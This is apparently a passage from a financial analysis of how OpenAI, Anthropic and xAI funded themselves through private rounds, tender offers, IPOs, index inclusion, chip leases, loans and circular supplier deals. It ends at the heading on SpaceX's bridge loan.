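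In 2013, Ritter, Xiaohui Gao and Zhongyan Zhu argued that technological change had made it more attractive for small companies to sell themselves to a larger one than to stay independent. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz objected that technology changed everywhere, while the decline in IPOs was mostly American. The NBER summary gives another reason to doubt that acquisitions fully explain the decline. Of the startups first funded in 1992, 11% were still private ten years later, compared with 26% of those first funded in 2006, so many companies were neither listing nor selling themselves. Acquisitions may well explain why so few small companies list, but they can't explain why OpenAI stayed private at $500 billion, a price hardly any buyer could pay.

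Founders' wish for control better explains why the largest companies stayed private. In a survey that Ewens and Farre-Mensa cite, finance chiefs of successful private companies said the main reason not to list was to keep control and ownership. Venture capital funds usually want an IPO or a sale, because that is how they get their money back.

Ewens and Farre-Mensa tested whether founders' control affects how long companies stay private by using differences in the wealth of state pension funds, which invest in venture capital. Comparing founders with large and small stakes directly would be misleading, because better startups tend to leave their founders with more shares and are also more likely to go public. When a state's pension funds were rich, venture money was plentiful, and founders there gave up less of their company for the same sum. Founders who kept larger stakes for this reason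 were less likely to have listed or sold the company seven years later. This test of control is valid only if pension money affected IPOs solely through founders' stakes. If it also made later private funding easier in the same state, the result partly reflects cheap capital.

The two explanations are compatible. Founders presumably disliked giving up control in the 1980s as well, but they had fewer ways to raise large sums without an IPO. Multi-class shares have since made keeping control a weaker reason to stay private.

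### Private money and tender offers

New capital was the benefit of an IPO that companies could most easily get privately. *Do Mega-IPOs From Companies Like SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, a commentary from the investment adviser Cambridge Associates, notes that OpenAI raised more than $120 billion in a private round in early 2026. That is more than SpaceX or Anthropic raised in their record IPOs. In April 2026, Axios' *Why Anthropic and OpenAI want to go public* pointed out that neither company needed to list immediately. According to the article, the trouble was that both expected to be worth trillions of dollars, and private money was plentiful but "not bottomless".

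Cash for employees and early investors was harder to arrange. AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, which employees of a private company can't turn into cash until somebody buys them. The usual solution is a tender offer, an organised sale of shares held by employees or early investors. The company decides who may sell, how much and when, and it can choose the buyers. It receives no money from the sale because these are secondary shares, meaning that existing shareholders are selling them.

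OpenAI's tender offers grew quickly. In late 2024, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to buy $1.6 billion of shares, and each current employee could sell up to $10 million worth, according to Fortune (2024). In October 2025, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. RTÉ named the buyers as SoftBank, the venture capital firms Thrive Capital and Dragoneer, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the asset manager T. Rowe Price.

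OpenAI had allowed sales of up to $10.3 billion in that offer, so about a third of the permitted amount went unsold. OpenAI may have been running short of buyers, or employees may have kept their shares because they expected the price to rise. The second seems more likely, because the sale exceeded the $6 billion that Sharecast News (2025) reported as OpenAI's original target.

SpaceX's shareholders sold shares in December 2025 at a price that valued the company at $800 billion. Two months later, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic was arranging a tender offer alongside its funding round. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, Anthropic planned to let current and former staff with at least a year's service sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares to outside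 investors.

These sums were huge for employees but small relative to the companies' valuations. OpenAI's $6.6 billion was 1.3% of the company. At that rate, a company worth $1 trillion would need buyers for $13 billion of shares in each tender offer, which is probably manageable. Buying out early investors would be harder. If venture funds and other early backers owned a fifth of the same company and wanted to sell, buyers would need $200 billion, thirty times what OpenAI's staff sold. Early investors also had reason to sell. The Economist reported that institutions that had invested in venture capital and private equity funds were asking for some of their money back before they would commit more.

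An IPO doesn't solve this immediately. Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of shares in Anthropic's IPO, less than half of what the company had planned to let staff sell in February. But once their agreements not to sell expired, they could sell on the public market without waiting for the company to organise a sale. Cambridge Associates expected this to take time at SpaceX too, where some of the dates when holders could sell depended on the share price.

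### Acquisitions and prices without an exchange

When a listed company pays for an acquisition with its own shares, the seller knows what they are worth that day and can usually sell them. Private shares are less convenient because the seller has to trust the last funding round's valuation and then wait for a tender offer or an IPO.

AI companies still made acquisitions while they were private. The April Axios article reported that Anthropic had paid around $400 million for Coefficient Bio, a company developing AI models for biology, and that OpenAI had bought the technology talk show TBPN for "low hundreds of millions". These purchases were too small to show whether a private company could make a large acquisition, since $400 million was only about a thousandth of Anthropic's valuation. SpaceX's merger with xAI was far larger and also took place between private companies, but Musk ran both.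 An AI developer would have a much harder time buying a large listed company with private shares, because thousands of shareholders would have to give up stock they could sell any day for stock they couldn't readily sell.

Shares in private companies also had no public price. Staff and investors relied on the price in the latest funding round or tender offer, which a few buyers had agreed with the company. That price could stay unchanged for months, and they had little else to tell them what the shares were worth between deals. OpenAI's valuation jumped from $300 billion to $500 billion with its October 2025 tender offer. An employee who sold Anthropic shares at the planned $350 billion valuation would have sold before their value more than doubled by May, when the company was valued at $965 billion.

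More people depend on a company's valuation as it grows. At close to $1 trillion, they include thousands of employees, many funds and any companies it wants to buy. But a daily share price can be a poor guide to what a company is worth. Anthropic's shares closed below their $83 IPO price on 25 November and at $121.04 on 3 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), so investors had evidently not settled on its value.

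### Small investors and index funds

Ordinary investors had largely missed the growth of large private companies. The NBER summary warned in 2020 that many of the most successful American companies were absent from small investors' portfolios and from index funds. But mutual fund managers such as T. Rowe Price could buy private shares for their customers, and Axios wrote in April that Anthropic and OpenAI could raise money from individuals without listing.

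An index fund copies a published list of shares, such as the Nasdaq-100, and holds each in proportion to its weight on the list. When a company joins the list, the funds have to buy its shares regardless of the price. A private company cannot join these lists and has no substitute for this demand.

Until 2026, a newly listed company usually had to wait for it too. The Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, normally required at least three months of trading. It also required a free float of at least 10%, meaning that the public had to be able to trade at least a tenth of the shares. The rules published by Nasdaq (2026) changed this from 1 May:

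1. After a new company's seventh trading day, Nasdaq ranks it by the value of all its shares, including unlisted ones.
2. If it would be among the 40 largest companies in the index, it can normally join after 15 trading days.
3. It needs no minimum free float, but its weight in the index depends on at most three times the shares that the public can trade.

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion sells 5% of its shares to the public for $75 billion. It ranks at $1.5 trillion for admission to the index, but index funds weight it at $225 billion. Without the limit in the third rule, the funds would have to buy far more shares than the small public supply could easily provide.

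SpaceX and Anthropic both benefited. SpaceX planned to sell fewer than 5% of its shares, according to Axios' *Surprise! S&P will not change its rules to get SpaceX in early* (2026). Anthropic sold 980 million shares, about 7.5% of the roughly 13 billion implied by its share price and market value in early December. Under the old rules, both companies would probably have had to wait until more of their shares could trade. SpaceX joined the index in July, a month after its IPO. Anthropic's fifteenth trading day fell in December, when Nasdaq reshuffles the whole index, so it was due to join with the other changes on 21 December.

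FTSE Russell, which runs another widely used family of American indexes, went further, announcing in May that it would add large IPOs after the fifth trading day (FTSE Russell, 2026). A company could qualify with an initial free float below 5% if enough shares were due to become tradable within a year. Advisor.ca's *FTSE Russell to shake things up in upcoming reconstitution* reported that the minimum size was $17.5 billion and that clients had asked for the change because they expected SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to list.

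S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) kept its existing rules for the S&P 500 after considering whether to halve the 12-month waiting period and exempt very large companies from the other tests. A company must still have a free float of at least 10% and have made a profit both in its latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. SpaceX could therefore join no earlier than June 2027, and Anthropic, which had just reported a quarterly operating loss, no earlier than November 2027. S&P did loosen the free-float rule for its much broader total-market indexes.

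Companies had some influence over these changes. Reuters reported that SpaceX's advisers had approached Nasdaq and other index providers about joining their indexes sooner, according to The Deep Dive's *Did Nasdaq Rewrite Its Index Rules for SpaceX?* Nasdaq also had a commercial interest, because it runs both the index and an exchange that competes for listings. It announced the new rules in March, and SpaceX chose Nasdaq within weeks of their taking effect. Parekh, whose newsletter has criticised the rules, compares index funds to geese force-fed for foie gras.

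The companies benefit less than the criticism might suggest. Funds with more than $800 billion in assets follow the Nasdaq-100, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites estimates that they would buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares. JPMorgan expected more than $12 billion, according to Parekh. At the price on 3 December, purchases of this size would equal between 5% and 10% of the shares sold in the IPO, enough to affect the price for a while. But investors who expect the purchases can buy first and sell to the funds, and The Queenslander's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day it joined. The funds also buy mostly from other shareholders, so the company gets none of this money unless it issues new shares.

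## How much private investors, lenders and suppliers could provide

Between February and May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced private funding rounds worth $217 billion, well above the $156 billion that SpaceX and Anthropic raised in their IPOs. But at least $95 billion came from companies that sell the two developers chips or data-centre capacity, and some of the money had not arrived when the rounds closed. Whether private sources were running out depends on how much money investment funds, lenders and suppliers could each provide, and on what terms.

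### The case that private money was running out

The Economist reported in December 2025 that private funds' assets under management had grown by 10% a year from 2012 to 2021 and then stayed at just over $20 trillion. At the earlier rate, they would have reached about $29 trillion by 2025. The world's listed shares were worth some $130 trillion, more than six times the private funds' actual assets.

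The $20 trillion covers property, infrastructure, buyouts and private loans as well as startups, so most of it was never available to AI developers. Both figures measure what investors already own, not cash they have available to invest. A stock-market fund manager who wants Anthropic shares can sell some Microsoft shares that morning to pay for them. A venture capital fund can't easily sell its startups, so it needs new cash from its own investors, who wanted some of their money back first. By staying private, the largest startups therefore helped reduce the private funding they relied on.

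The Economist's worry about relying on a few backers was already pressing, because OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025 was larger than any previous IPO.

### An $80 billion round with a 5% limit

Anthropic's IPO brought the company about $79 billion, and Google announced plans in June 2026 to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Suppose a private developer wants $80 billion from funds that put no more than 5% of their assets into any one company. Together, the funds need:

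assets needed = size of the round ÷ share of assets still free under the limit

They need $80 billion ÷ 0.05, or $1.6 trillion, if none of them owns any of the developer yet, and more if they already own some.

| Assets already in the developer | Room left | Assets needed | Share of all private assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | $1.6tn | 8% |
| 2% | 3% | $2.7tn | 13% |
| 4% | 1% | $8.0tn | 40% |

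So the first such round is fairly easy, but later ones quickly get hard. A rising valuation also reduces how much more existing backers can buy, because the developer becomes a larger share of their assets. If a fund had 2% of its assets in Anthropic after the February round and the value of its other holdings didn't change, it would have had about 4.6% by the end of May without buying any more shares.

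Public investors with the same limit would also need $1.6 trillion, but for them that is only about 1.2% of the market.

Actual limits vary a lot. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that Destiny Tech100, a fund specialising in private companies, had about 18% of its assets in Anthropic. Other funds might cap their exposure to AI as a whole. If three developers each wanted $80 billion and the funds capped their combined stake in all three at 5% of their assets, the funds would need $4.8 trillion in assets, nearly a quarter of all private assets.

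### The rounds that closed

The private rounds of early 2026 were about this size, and investors filled them. The table compares them with OpenAI's two earlier rounds, whose amounts come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). The last column shows the money raised divided by the post-money valuation.

| Round | Amount | Post-money valuation | Share of the company sold |
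|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6bn | $157bn | 4% |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40bn | $300bn | 13% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | 8% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | 14% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | 7% |

Anthropic raised more than twice as much in May as in February while selling a smaller share of the company, which would be unlikely if private money were scarce.

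Most of Anthropic's money came from funds. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, and the investment firm Coatue led the February round, which also included part of the money that Microsoft and Nvidia had already promised (Anthropic, 2026). Four American investment firms, Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, led the May round. According to Anthropic (2026), $15 billion of that round was money that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, had committed earlier. The other $50 billion came from funds and three memory chip makers, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix.

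The two announcements support the concern about concentration. Of the 27 investment firms that Anthropic named in May, 21 had also appeared on its February list. Of the 24 firms besides SoftBank that OpenAI named in March, 16 also invested in Anthropic that year. These firms were evidently willing to keep investing, but the group was not growing much.

OpenAI, by contrast, raised 90% of its $122 billion round from three companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion and that Nvidia and SoftBank put in $30 billion each. According to OpenAI (2026), individuals contributed over $3 billion of the remaining $12 billion through their banks, and the rest came from Microsoft and the 24 investment firms. The firms therefore supplied less than $9 billion, a small fraction of what funds gave Anthropic two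 months later.

The funds may have had no more money to give OpenAI, or they may have had money and preferred not to spend it on OpenAI at that price. Rolfes (2026), in *Ranking the AI Giants*, a report for the data company PitchBook, calculated that investors were paying 42 times annual revenue for OpenAI and 27 times for Anthropic. The second explanation is more likely, since many of the same firms then provided tens of billions of dollars for Anthropic in the May round.

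In April, Axios judged that neither company needed to list at once, partly because of money from Middle Eastern sovereign funds. One of these funds, MGX of Abu Dhabi, invested in all three of the 2026 rounds. The later record supports Axios. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its lifetime and still had $131 billion of it. The IPO as first planned would have raised no more than private investors had just supplied. Two days before the listing, Anthropic proposed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $56 billion to $63 billion.

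By November there was a hint of resistance to OpenAI's price. Francis, in *Is there an AI bubble?*, an online map of AI companies' deals, wrote that OpenAI was raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, "less than it sought". That was still 47% above its March valuation. OpenAI had found the limit of what investors would pay per share, but this doesn't show that they had run out of money.

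### Promises and cash

OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital", and much of it had not yet been paid in March. According to Bloomberg, $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI companies' deals with one another, reports that SoftBank sent its last $10 billion on 1 October. If that payment was part of the same round, OpenAI had received at most $77 billion when the round closed.

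Amazon's $35 billion matters for how long OpenAI could stay private. The Economist wrote in December 2025 that the company reportedly expected to use up another $115 billion before it became profitable in 2030. The full round would have covered that with $7 billion to spare, but without Amazon's money it would have fallen $28 billion short.

Amazon's condition also gave OpenAI a direct financial reason to list. An IPO would raise money from public investors and could release another $35 billion from Amazon. The condition did not force OpenAI to list, because the company could also get Amazon's money by reaching the milestone. But it is one of the few deal terms that encouraged a developer to go public.

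Anthropic's backers attached conditions too. Amazon invested $5 billion in April and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more in stages, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Cape Fear Advisors, citing Amazon's quarterly report, says Anthropic can draw on this money as Amazon delivers the promised computing capacity. In return, Anthropic issues convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, or ordinary shares once it has listed. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that $15 billion was still available at the end of July and that the arrangement ends 30 months after a listing, which would be May 2029.

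Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, Rijo found in the contracts published with the S-1, where Anthropic redacted the targets. If Anthropic's customers cut their spending, Amazon's money would still arrive with the capacity, though Anthropic would have to pay for using that capacity. Google's money might not arrive at all, even though Anthropic would need it more. IPO investors pay at the offering and can't ask for their money back if revenue later disappoints.

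### Why lenders want steady revenue or collateral

Companies usually prefer to borrow when they can, because borrowing doesn't dilute the owners' stakes. But ordinary bank loans were a minor source of money for young AI developers. In March, OpenAI had a credit line of about $4.7 billion from 11 banks, which was less than 4% of its funding round, and it had not used any of it.

At best, a lender gets its loan back with interest. It gains nothing extra if the company becomes worth trillions, so it cares mostly about what happens if the company does badly. For example, a bank might lend $10 billion for a year to a developer that has a 20% chance of failing and leaving nothing to repay the loan.

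- To break even on average, the bank must receive $12.5 billion in the cases where the developer survives, because 80% of $12.5 billion is $10 billion. It has to charge 25% interest.
- If the bank can seize chips worth $6 billion when the developer fails, it breaks even at 10%.
- If steady revenue cuts the chance of failure to 2%, the bank breaks even at about 2%, even without the chips.

An investor who expects the shares to triple if the developer survives would accept the original odds. Companies with large losses therefore mostly sell shares, and those that want to borrow need collateral. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to accounts that Cape Fear Advisors cites from press reports. It had no spare cash flow to pay interest.

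### Chip leases and data-centre debt

Chips make awkward collateral because they lose much of their value within a few years. A lender that expects to recover $6 billion by selling them may get only half that if newer chips have pushed down their price. The usual remedy is for a financially stronger company to guarantee the loan.

The largest chip lease for Anthropic shows how this works:

1. Apollo and Blackstone, two investment firms, arrange about $35 billion of debt for a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal.
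2. The vehicle buys AI chips of Google's design and leases them to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic pays rent, which the vehicle uses to pay the lenders.
4. If the money falls short, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, stands behind $29 billion of the debt.

Augment splits the debt into $31 billion of A notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. In deals like this, holders of B notes normally receive higher interest and take losses first. If the vehicle recovered only $30 billion before any help from Broadcom, the B notes would be worthless and holders of the A notes would lose $1 billion.

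Anthropic gets $35 billion worth of chips without paying for them upfront, and the financing vehicle owes the debt. But lenders depend on Anthropic alone for repayment of only about $6 billion. They could rely on Broadcom for the rest, so the deal is better evidence of Broadcom's creditworthiness than of Anthropic's.

Loans for data-centre buildings are similar but can run longer because buildings last longer. Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site owned by TeraWulf, a data-centre company. The owner of a site like this can show lenders two decades of contracted rent. But that rent depends on the tenant's ability to pay, and few lenders would want to predict the finances of a five-year-old AI company as far ahead as 2047.

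Suppliers have helped here too, but even Nvidia, the world's leading AI chip company, limited how much of its customer's risk it would take on. In August 2026, it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for land, power and buildings at an Ohio data centre for OpenAI, according to Lee, who cites Nvidia's quarterly report. The site would have about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Nvidia would be its only chip supplier. Lee writes that the guarantee was originally going to be $250 billion.

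The wider credit market was still growing quickly. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, examined AI borrowing in a report on 13 November. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of it, gives these figures:

- Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.
- This borrowing made up about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6%. Investment-grade bonds are those with a low estimated risk of default.
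- The extra interest that investment-grade borrowers paid over the government's rate had barely changed since the Fed's previous report. For riskier borrowers it had risen slightly.

That extra interest had not jumped, as it should have if lenders had been running out of money or becoming less willing to lend, so there was little sign of a general credit squeeze. But large technology companies with strong cash flows did most of this borrowing. Their cheap debt helped OpenAI and Anthropic only indirectly, by funding data centres that the developers then rented.

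Lenders were also approaching a concentration problem. The largest American bank groups had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and others involved in AI finance, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Seven large technology companies had over $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put their AI commitments that do not count as debt, such as leases, contracts and guarantees, at $3 trillion. A lender who looked only at the debt would therefore see about a fifth of what these companies might have to pay.

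### Why new equity lets a company borrow more

Money from selling shares can also make borrowing easier. Suppose a developer wants to buy a $50 billion data centre, and its lenders will lend only what they could recover if the site lost 40% of its value. They will lend at most $30 billion, so the developer must put in $20 billion of its own, or one dollar of equity for every $1.50 of debt.

At that ratio, the $79 billion Anthropic received from its IPO could support about $118 billion of loans, and together they could pay for nearly $200 billion of data centres. Anthropic mostly rents, but its cash still helps its landlords borrow, because lenders worry less about a tenant that has enough cash to cover years of rent.

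This is a good argument for selling shares but a weaker one for selling them to the public, because a dollar of private equity gives lenders the same protection. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's May round would have supported almost $100 billion of debt. Listing adds audited accounts and a daily share price, which make a borrower easier to assess, and lets the company raise more equity quickly if lenders get nervous.

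### Circular finance

Bloomberg Law's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) defines a circular deal as one in which a company invests in a business that then becomes a significant customer. For example, a chipmaker might pay $10 billion for new shares in a developer, which then spends that money on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make.

The chipmaker has recovered the $10 billion it paid for the developer's shares, so on balance it has spent only the $4 billion it cost to make the chips. It can report $10 billion in sales and $6 billion in profit, and it still owns the shares. This may be an excellent trade if the developer succeeds. But if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer, and its past sales will have been a poor guide to demand.

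Amazon's deal with Anthropic follows this pattern over a longer period. Amazon will invest up to $25 billion, and Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion. Amazon also reports a profit when its stake gains value. In the first quarter of 2026 it recorded a gain of $12.3 billion, mainly from its Anthropic shares. But even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion, Anthropic must find at least $85 billion of its minimum payments elsewhere.

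Broadcom's $42 billion of loans towards Anthropic's chip rent are more circular. The contract that Rijo examined forbids Broadcom to pay out any of the money in cash, so Anthropic can use the loans only to defer rent it owes Broadcom. Notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest instead of 9%.

SoftBank's final payment to OpenAI involved more companies. OpenAI counts it as equity, but SoftBank funded it with debt. Lee traces the money from bonds that SoftBank sold in September to OpenAI, which would spend it on data-centre rent and chips. The rent goes to an energy company linked to SoftBank, and the chip money goes to Nvidia, which owns OpenAI shares and has guaranteed payments at the Ohio site.

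Other AI companies have made similar deals. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, studied 972 investment links among 1,246 AI companies. According to Lee's account of the study, 55.2% of investment in AI companies between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI companies. In 16.1% of the investments by one AI company in another, the two companies also had a supply relationship. These circular deals made up 46.4% of the money AI companies invested in each other, so their average size was about four and a half times that of the other deals. If the 55.2% figure is a share of money rather than of deals, about a quarter of all money invested in AI companies came from a supplier or customer.

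Critics have warned about circular deals since at least September 2025, when Nvidia agreed to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to filling data centres with millions of Nvidia chips. Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, observed that almost every article about a possible AI bust mentioned such deals. The BIS compares them with the telecoms boom around 2000, when equipment makers lent phone companies money to buy the makers' equipment. In June 2026 it warned that an AI bust could disrupt credit markets as badly as the 2008 crisis did, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported its more specific concern that companies often disclose the terms poorly and may pledge the same asset, such as chips, to more than one lender.

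Global Finance's *The Circle Game* describes the annoyance of suppliers' chief executives at the word "circular". Anthropic said it brought in the memory-chip makers because these relationships would help it add compute reliably as demand grew. This is plausible, since a supplier with a stake in a customer has more reason to reserve scarce chips for it, but the explanation doesn't address the concern about what happens if demand falls.

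A better defence is that the developers have real customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost twice its compute costs, so it could have paid for that compute without any supplier's money. OpenAI's position was weaker. Only about 9% of its 2025 revenue came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, so most of the demand for its products came from outside the circle. But its costs were $34 billion, roughly half of which went to Microsoft. Customers paid for less than 40% of those costs, and OpenAI needed investors or its existing cash for the rest.

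Nvidia could afford to keep investing for a while. Its stakes in other companies grew from $35.1 billion in January 2026 to $93.9 billion in July, and Francis puts its revenue for the quarter to July at $96.2 billion. But it put $30 billion into OpenAI's March round, less than a third of the maximum it had agreed to six months before. Suppliers also have little reason to fund a customer's salaries or its purchases from their competitors. A developer that wants to choose its suppliers freely needs money from customers or from investors who don't sell chips.

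## How xAI reached the stock market through SpaceX

Of the three developers, xAI had the least customer revenue to cover its spending. It also bought many of its own chips and data centres upfront, while Anthropic mostly rented. In 2025, xAI and the social network X, which it owned, spent about $14 billion more than they earned. That was over four times their revenue, whereas OpenAI's operating loss was 1.6 times its revenue.

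### Spending and losses before the merger

xAI began operations in March 2023 and took over X, formerly Twitter, two years later. Musk controlled xAI, X and SpaceX throughout, so SpaceX could present their past results as if they had always been one company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) therefore gives figures for an AI segment that combines xAI and X, but no separate accounts for either.

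| AI segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.0bn | $2.6bn | $3.2bn | $0.8bn |
| Research and development | $0.2bn | $1.2bn | $5.1bn | $2.4bn |
| Operating loss | $4.0bn | $1.6bn | $6.4bn | $2.5bn |
| Capital expenditure | $0.5bn | $5.6bn | $12.7bn | $7.7bn |

The 2023 loss is misleading, because $3.8 billion of it was a write-down of the Twitter brand after Musk renamed the site. The later losses came mostly from compute. Research and development costs rose by $3.9 billion in 2025. SpaceX attributes $3.1 billion of the increase to the falling value of its chips and to cloud computing and other infrastructure, and most of the rest was pay.

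Little of the segment's revenue came from AI models. Advertising on X brought in $1.8 billion of the $3.2 billion in 2025, and the remaining $1.4 billion included X subscriptions and data licences. In 2024, nearly all of the segment's revenue came from X. Combined revenue from X and Grok subscriptions grew by $365 million in 2025, so Grok probably earned no more than a few hundred million dollars that year.

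In 2025, the AI segment had adjusted EBITDA of minus $1.2 billion and capital expenditure of $12.7 billion, which together give the $14 billion shortfall, before interest. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, the shortfall was $8.3 billion. Adjusted EBITDA is operating profit before depreciation, share-based pay and some one-off charges, and it roughly measures the cash a business earns before it invests. The calculation uses it instead of operating losses because those already include depreciation, the yearly cost of chips bought earlier.

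### Borrowing at 12%

By the end of 2025, X and xAI also owed $17.5 billion in loans and bonds, at high interest rates.

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| X loan from 2022 | $6.5bn | 12.4% |
| X loan from 2025 | $6.0bn | 9.8% |
| xAI loans from June 2025 | $2.0bn | About 12% |
| xAI bonds from June 2025 | $3.0bn | 12.5% |

At these rates, interest came to about $2 billion a year, more than 60% of the segment's revenue. Only xAI's $5 billion of the debt was for building up its AI business. X's $12.5 billion dated back to Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, according to Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan*. The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs* describes investor demand for xAI's debt as modest by the standards of the market for risky debt.

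Harsh terms from lenders are one sign that a company is being pushed towards public markets, and xAI's 12.5% interest rate is the best example among the three developers. The terms were probably improving, though. By December 2025, SpaceX estimated that xAI's bonds were worth about 6% more than their book value, which suggests that investors would have accepted a lower rate.

Private investors were still buying xAI's shares too, putting in $20 billion in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026). That was a very large round for a business with so little revenue, but at the early 2026 pace it would have covered the AI segment's shortfall for only about seven months.

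xAI had also leased chips and other equipment from Valor, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. The three leases require payments of $20.2 billion over their lives. From January to April 2026, xAI's payments to Valor averaged nearly $480 million a month.

### What an all-share merger changed

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 by exchanging shares. At the agreed valuations of $250 billion for xAI and $1 trillion for SpaceX, xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. The exchange brought xAI no cash, and SpaceX now owned a subsidiary that needed billions of dollars every quarter. SpaceX's shareholders would bear part of that cost.

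Suppose an investor owned 1% of SpaceX before the merger. In 2025, SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses spent only about $0.2 billion more than they earned, by the same measure of adjusted EBITDA minus capital expenditure, so her share of the shortfall was about $2 million. After the merger, she owned 0.8% of a company with a shortfall of $14.2 billion, and her share rose to $113 million. In return, she owned part of xAI, which might one day be worth far more than it cost.

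The price was generous to xAI, at 78 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. SpaceX's other businesses, which were profitable overall, were valued at about 65 times theirs. Faster growth does not appear to explain the higher multiple, because the AI segment's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 while that of Starlink's segment grew by 50%. Musk was also on both sides of the deal, so the two valuations are weaker evidence of what the companies were worth than a price agreed between independent parties.

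The merger immediately put SpaceX in technical default on a $1.5 billion credit line, because the terms limited debt at its subsidiaries and SpaceX had taken on X's and xAI's debts. SpaceX had borrowed nothing from the credit line, so the banks had no loan at risk, and they waived the default a month later.

### Why Starlink could not cover the difference

After the merger, SpaceX reported its business in three segments. Space launches rockets and develops Starship, its next-generation rocket. Connectivity is mainly Starlink, which sells satellite internet. The table gives the 2025 results from SpaceX's S-1, and the last column is adjusted EBITDA minus capital expenditure.

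| Segment | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital expenditure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4.1bn | −$0.7bn | $0.7bn | $3.8bn | −$3.2bn |
| Connectivity | $11.4bn | $4.4bn | $7.2bn | $4.2bn | +$3.0bn |
| AI | $3.2bn | −$6.4bn | −$1.2bn | $12.7bn | −$14.0bn |
| Total | $18.7bn | −$2.6bn | $6.6bn | $20.7bn | −$14.2bn |

Nearly all the money for AI had to come from investors and lenders. Starlink was the only segment with a surplus, and that $3.0 billion was slightly less than the Space segment needed. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* nevertheless describes Starlink as effectively subsidising xAI's spending.

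In 2025, private markets more than covered the shortfall at SpaceX, xAI and X. Together the companies raised $18.8 billion from selling shares and $16.1 billion from borrowing, and they repaid $6.9 billion of debt. Their cash more than doubled, to $24.7 billion. This is evidence against the idea that private money had run out.

The gap then widened quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, the group's capital expenditure on AI rose by $5.2 billion from a year earlier to $7.7 billion, out of a total of $10.1 billion. Connectivity's operating profit grew by only $155 million over the same period. Starlink had doubled its subscribers to 10.3 million, but its average monthly revenue per subscriber had fallen from $86 to $66 as it expanded abroad and offered cheaper plans.

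Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion during the quarter. Most of that decline came from SpaceX putting $7.8 billion into short-term securities that it could sell. Cash and securities together fell by only about $1 billion because SpaceX borrowed more and sold shares. Free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. At that rate, without new funding, the remaining $23.7 billion would have run out in under eight months.

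SpaceX nevertheless expected to have enough money for at least twelve months, partly because it could slow its data-centre spending and use the money elsewhere. Anthropic had less freedom to do this because its contracts required minimum spending. Much of the money xAI needed was for chips it had not yet bought. It could have bought fewer, at the risk of falling behind its competitors.

### The $20 billion bridge loan

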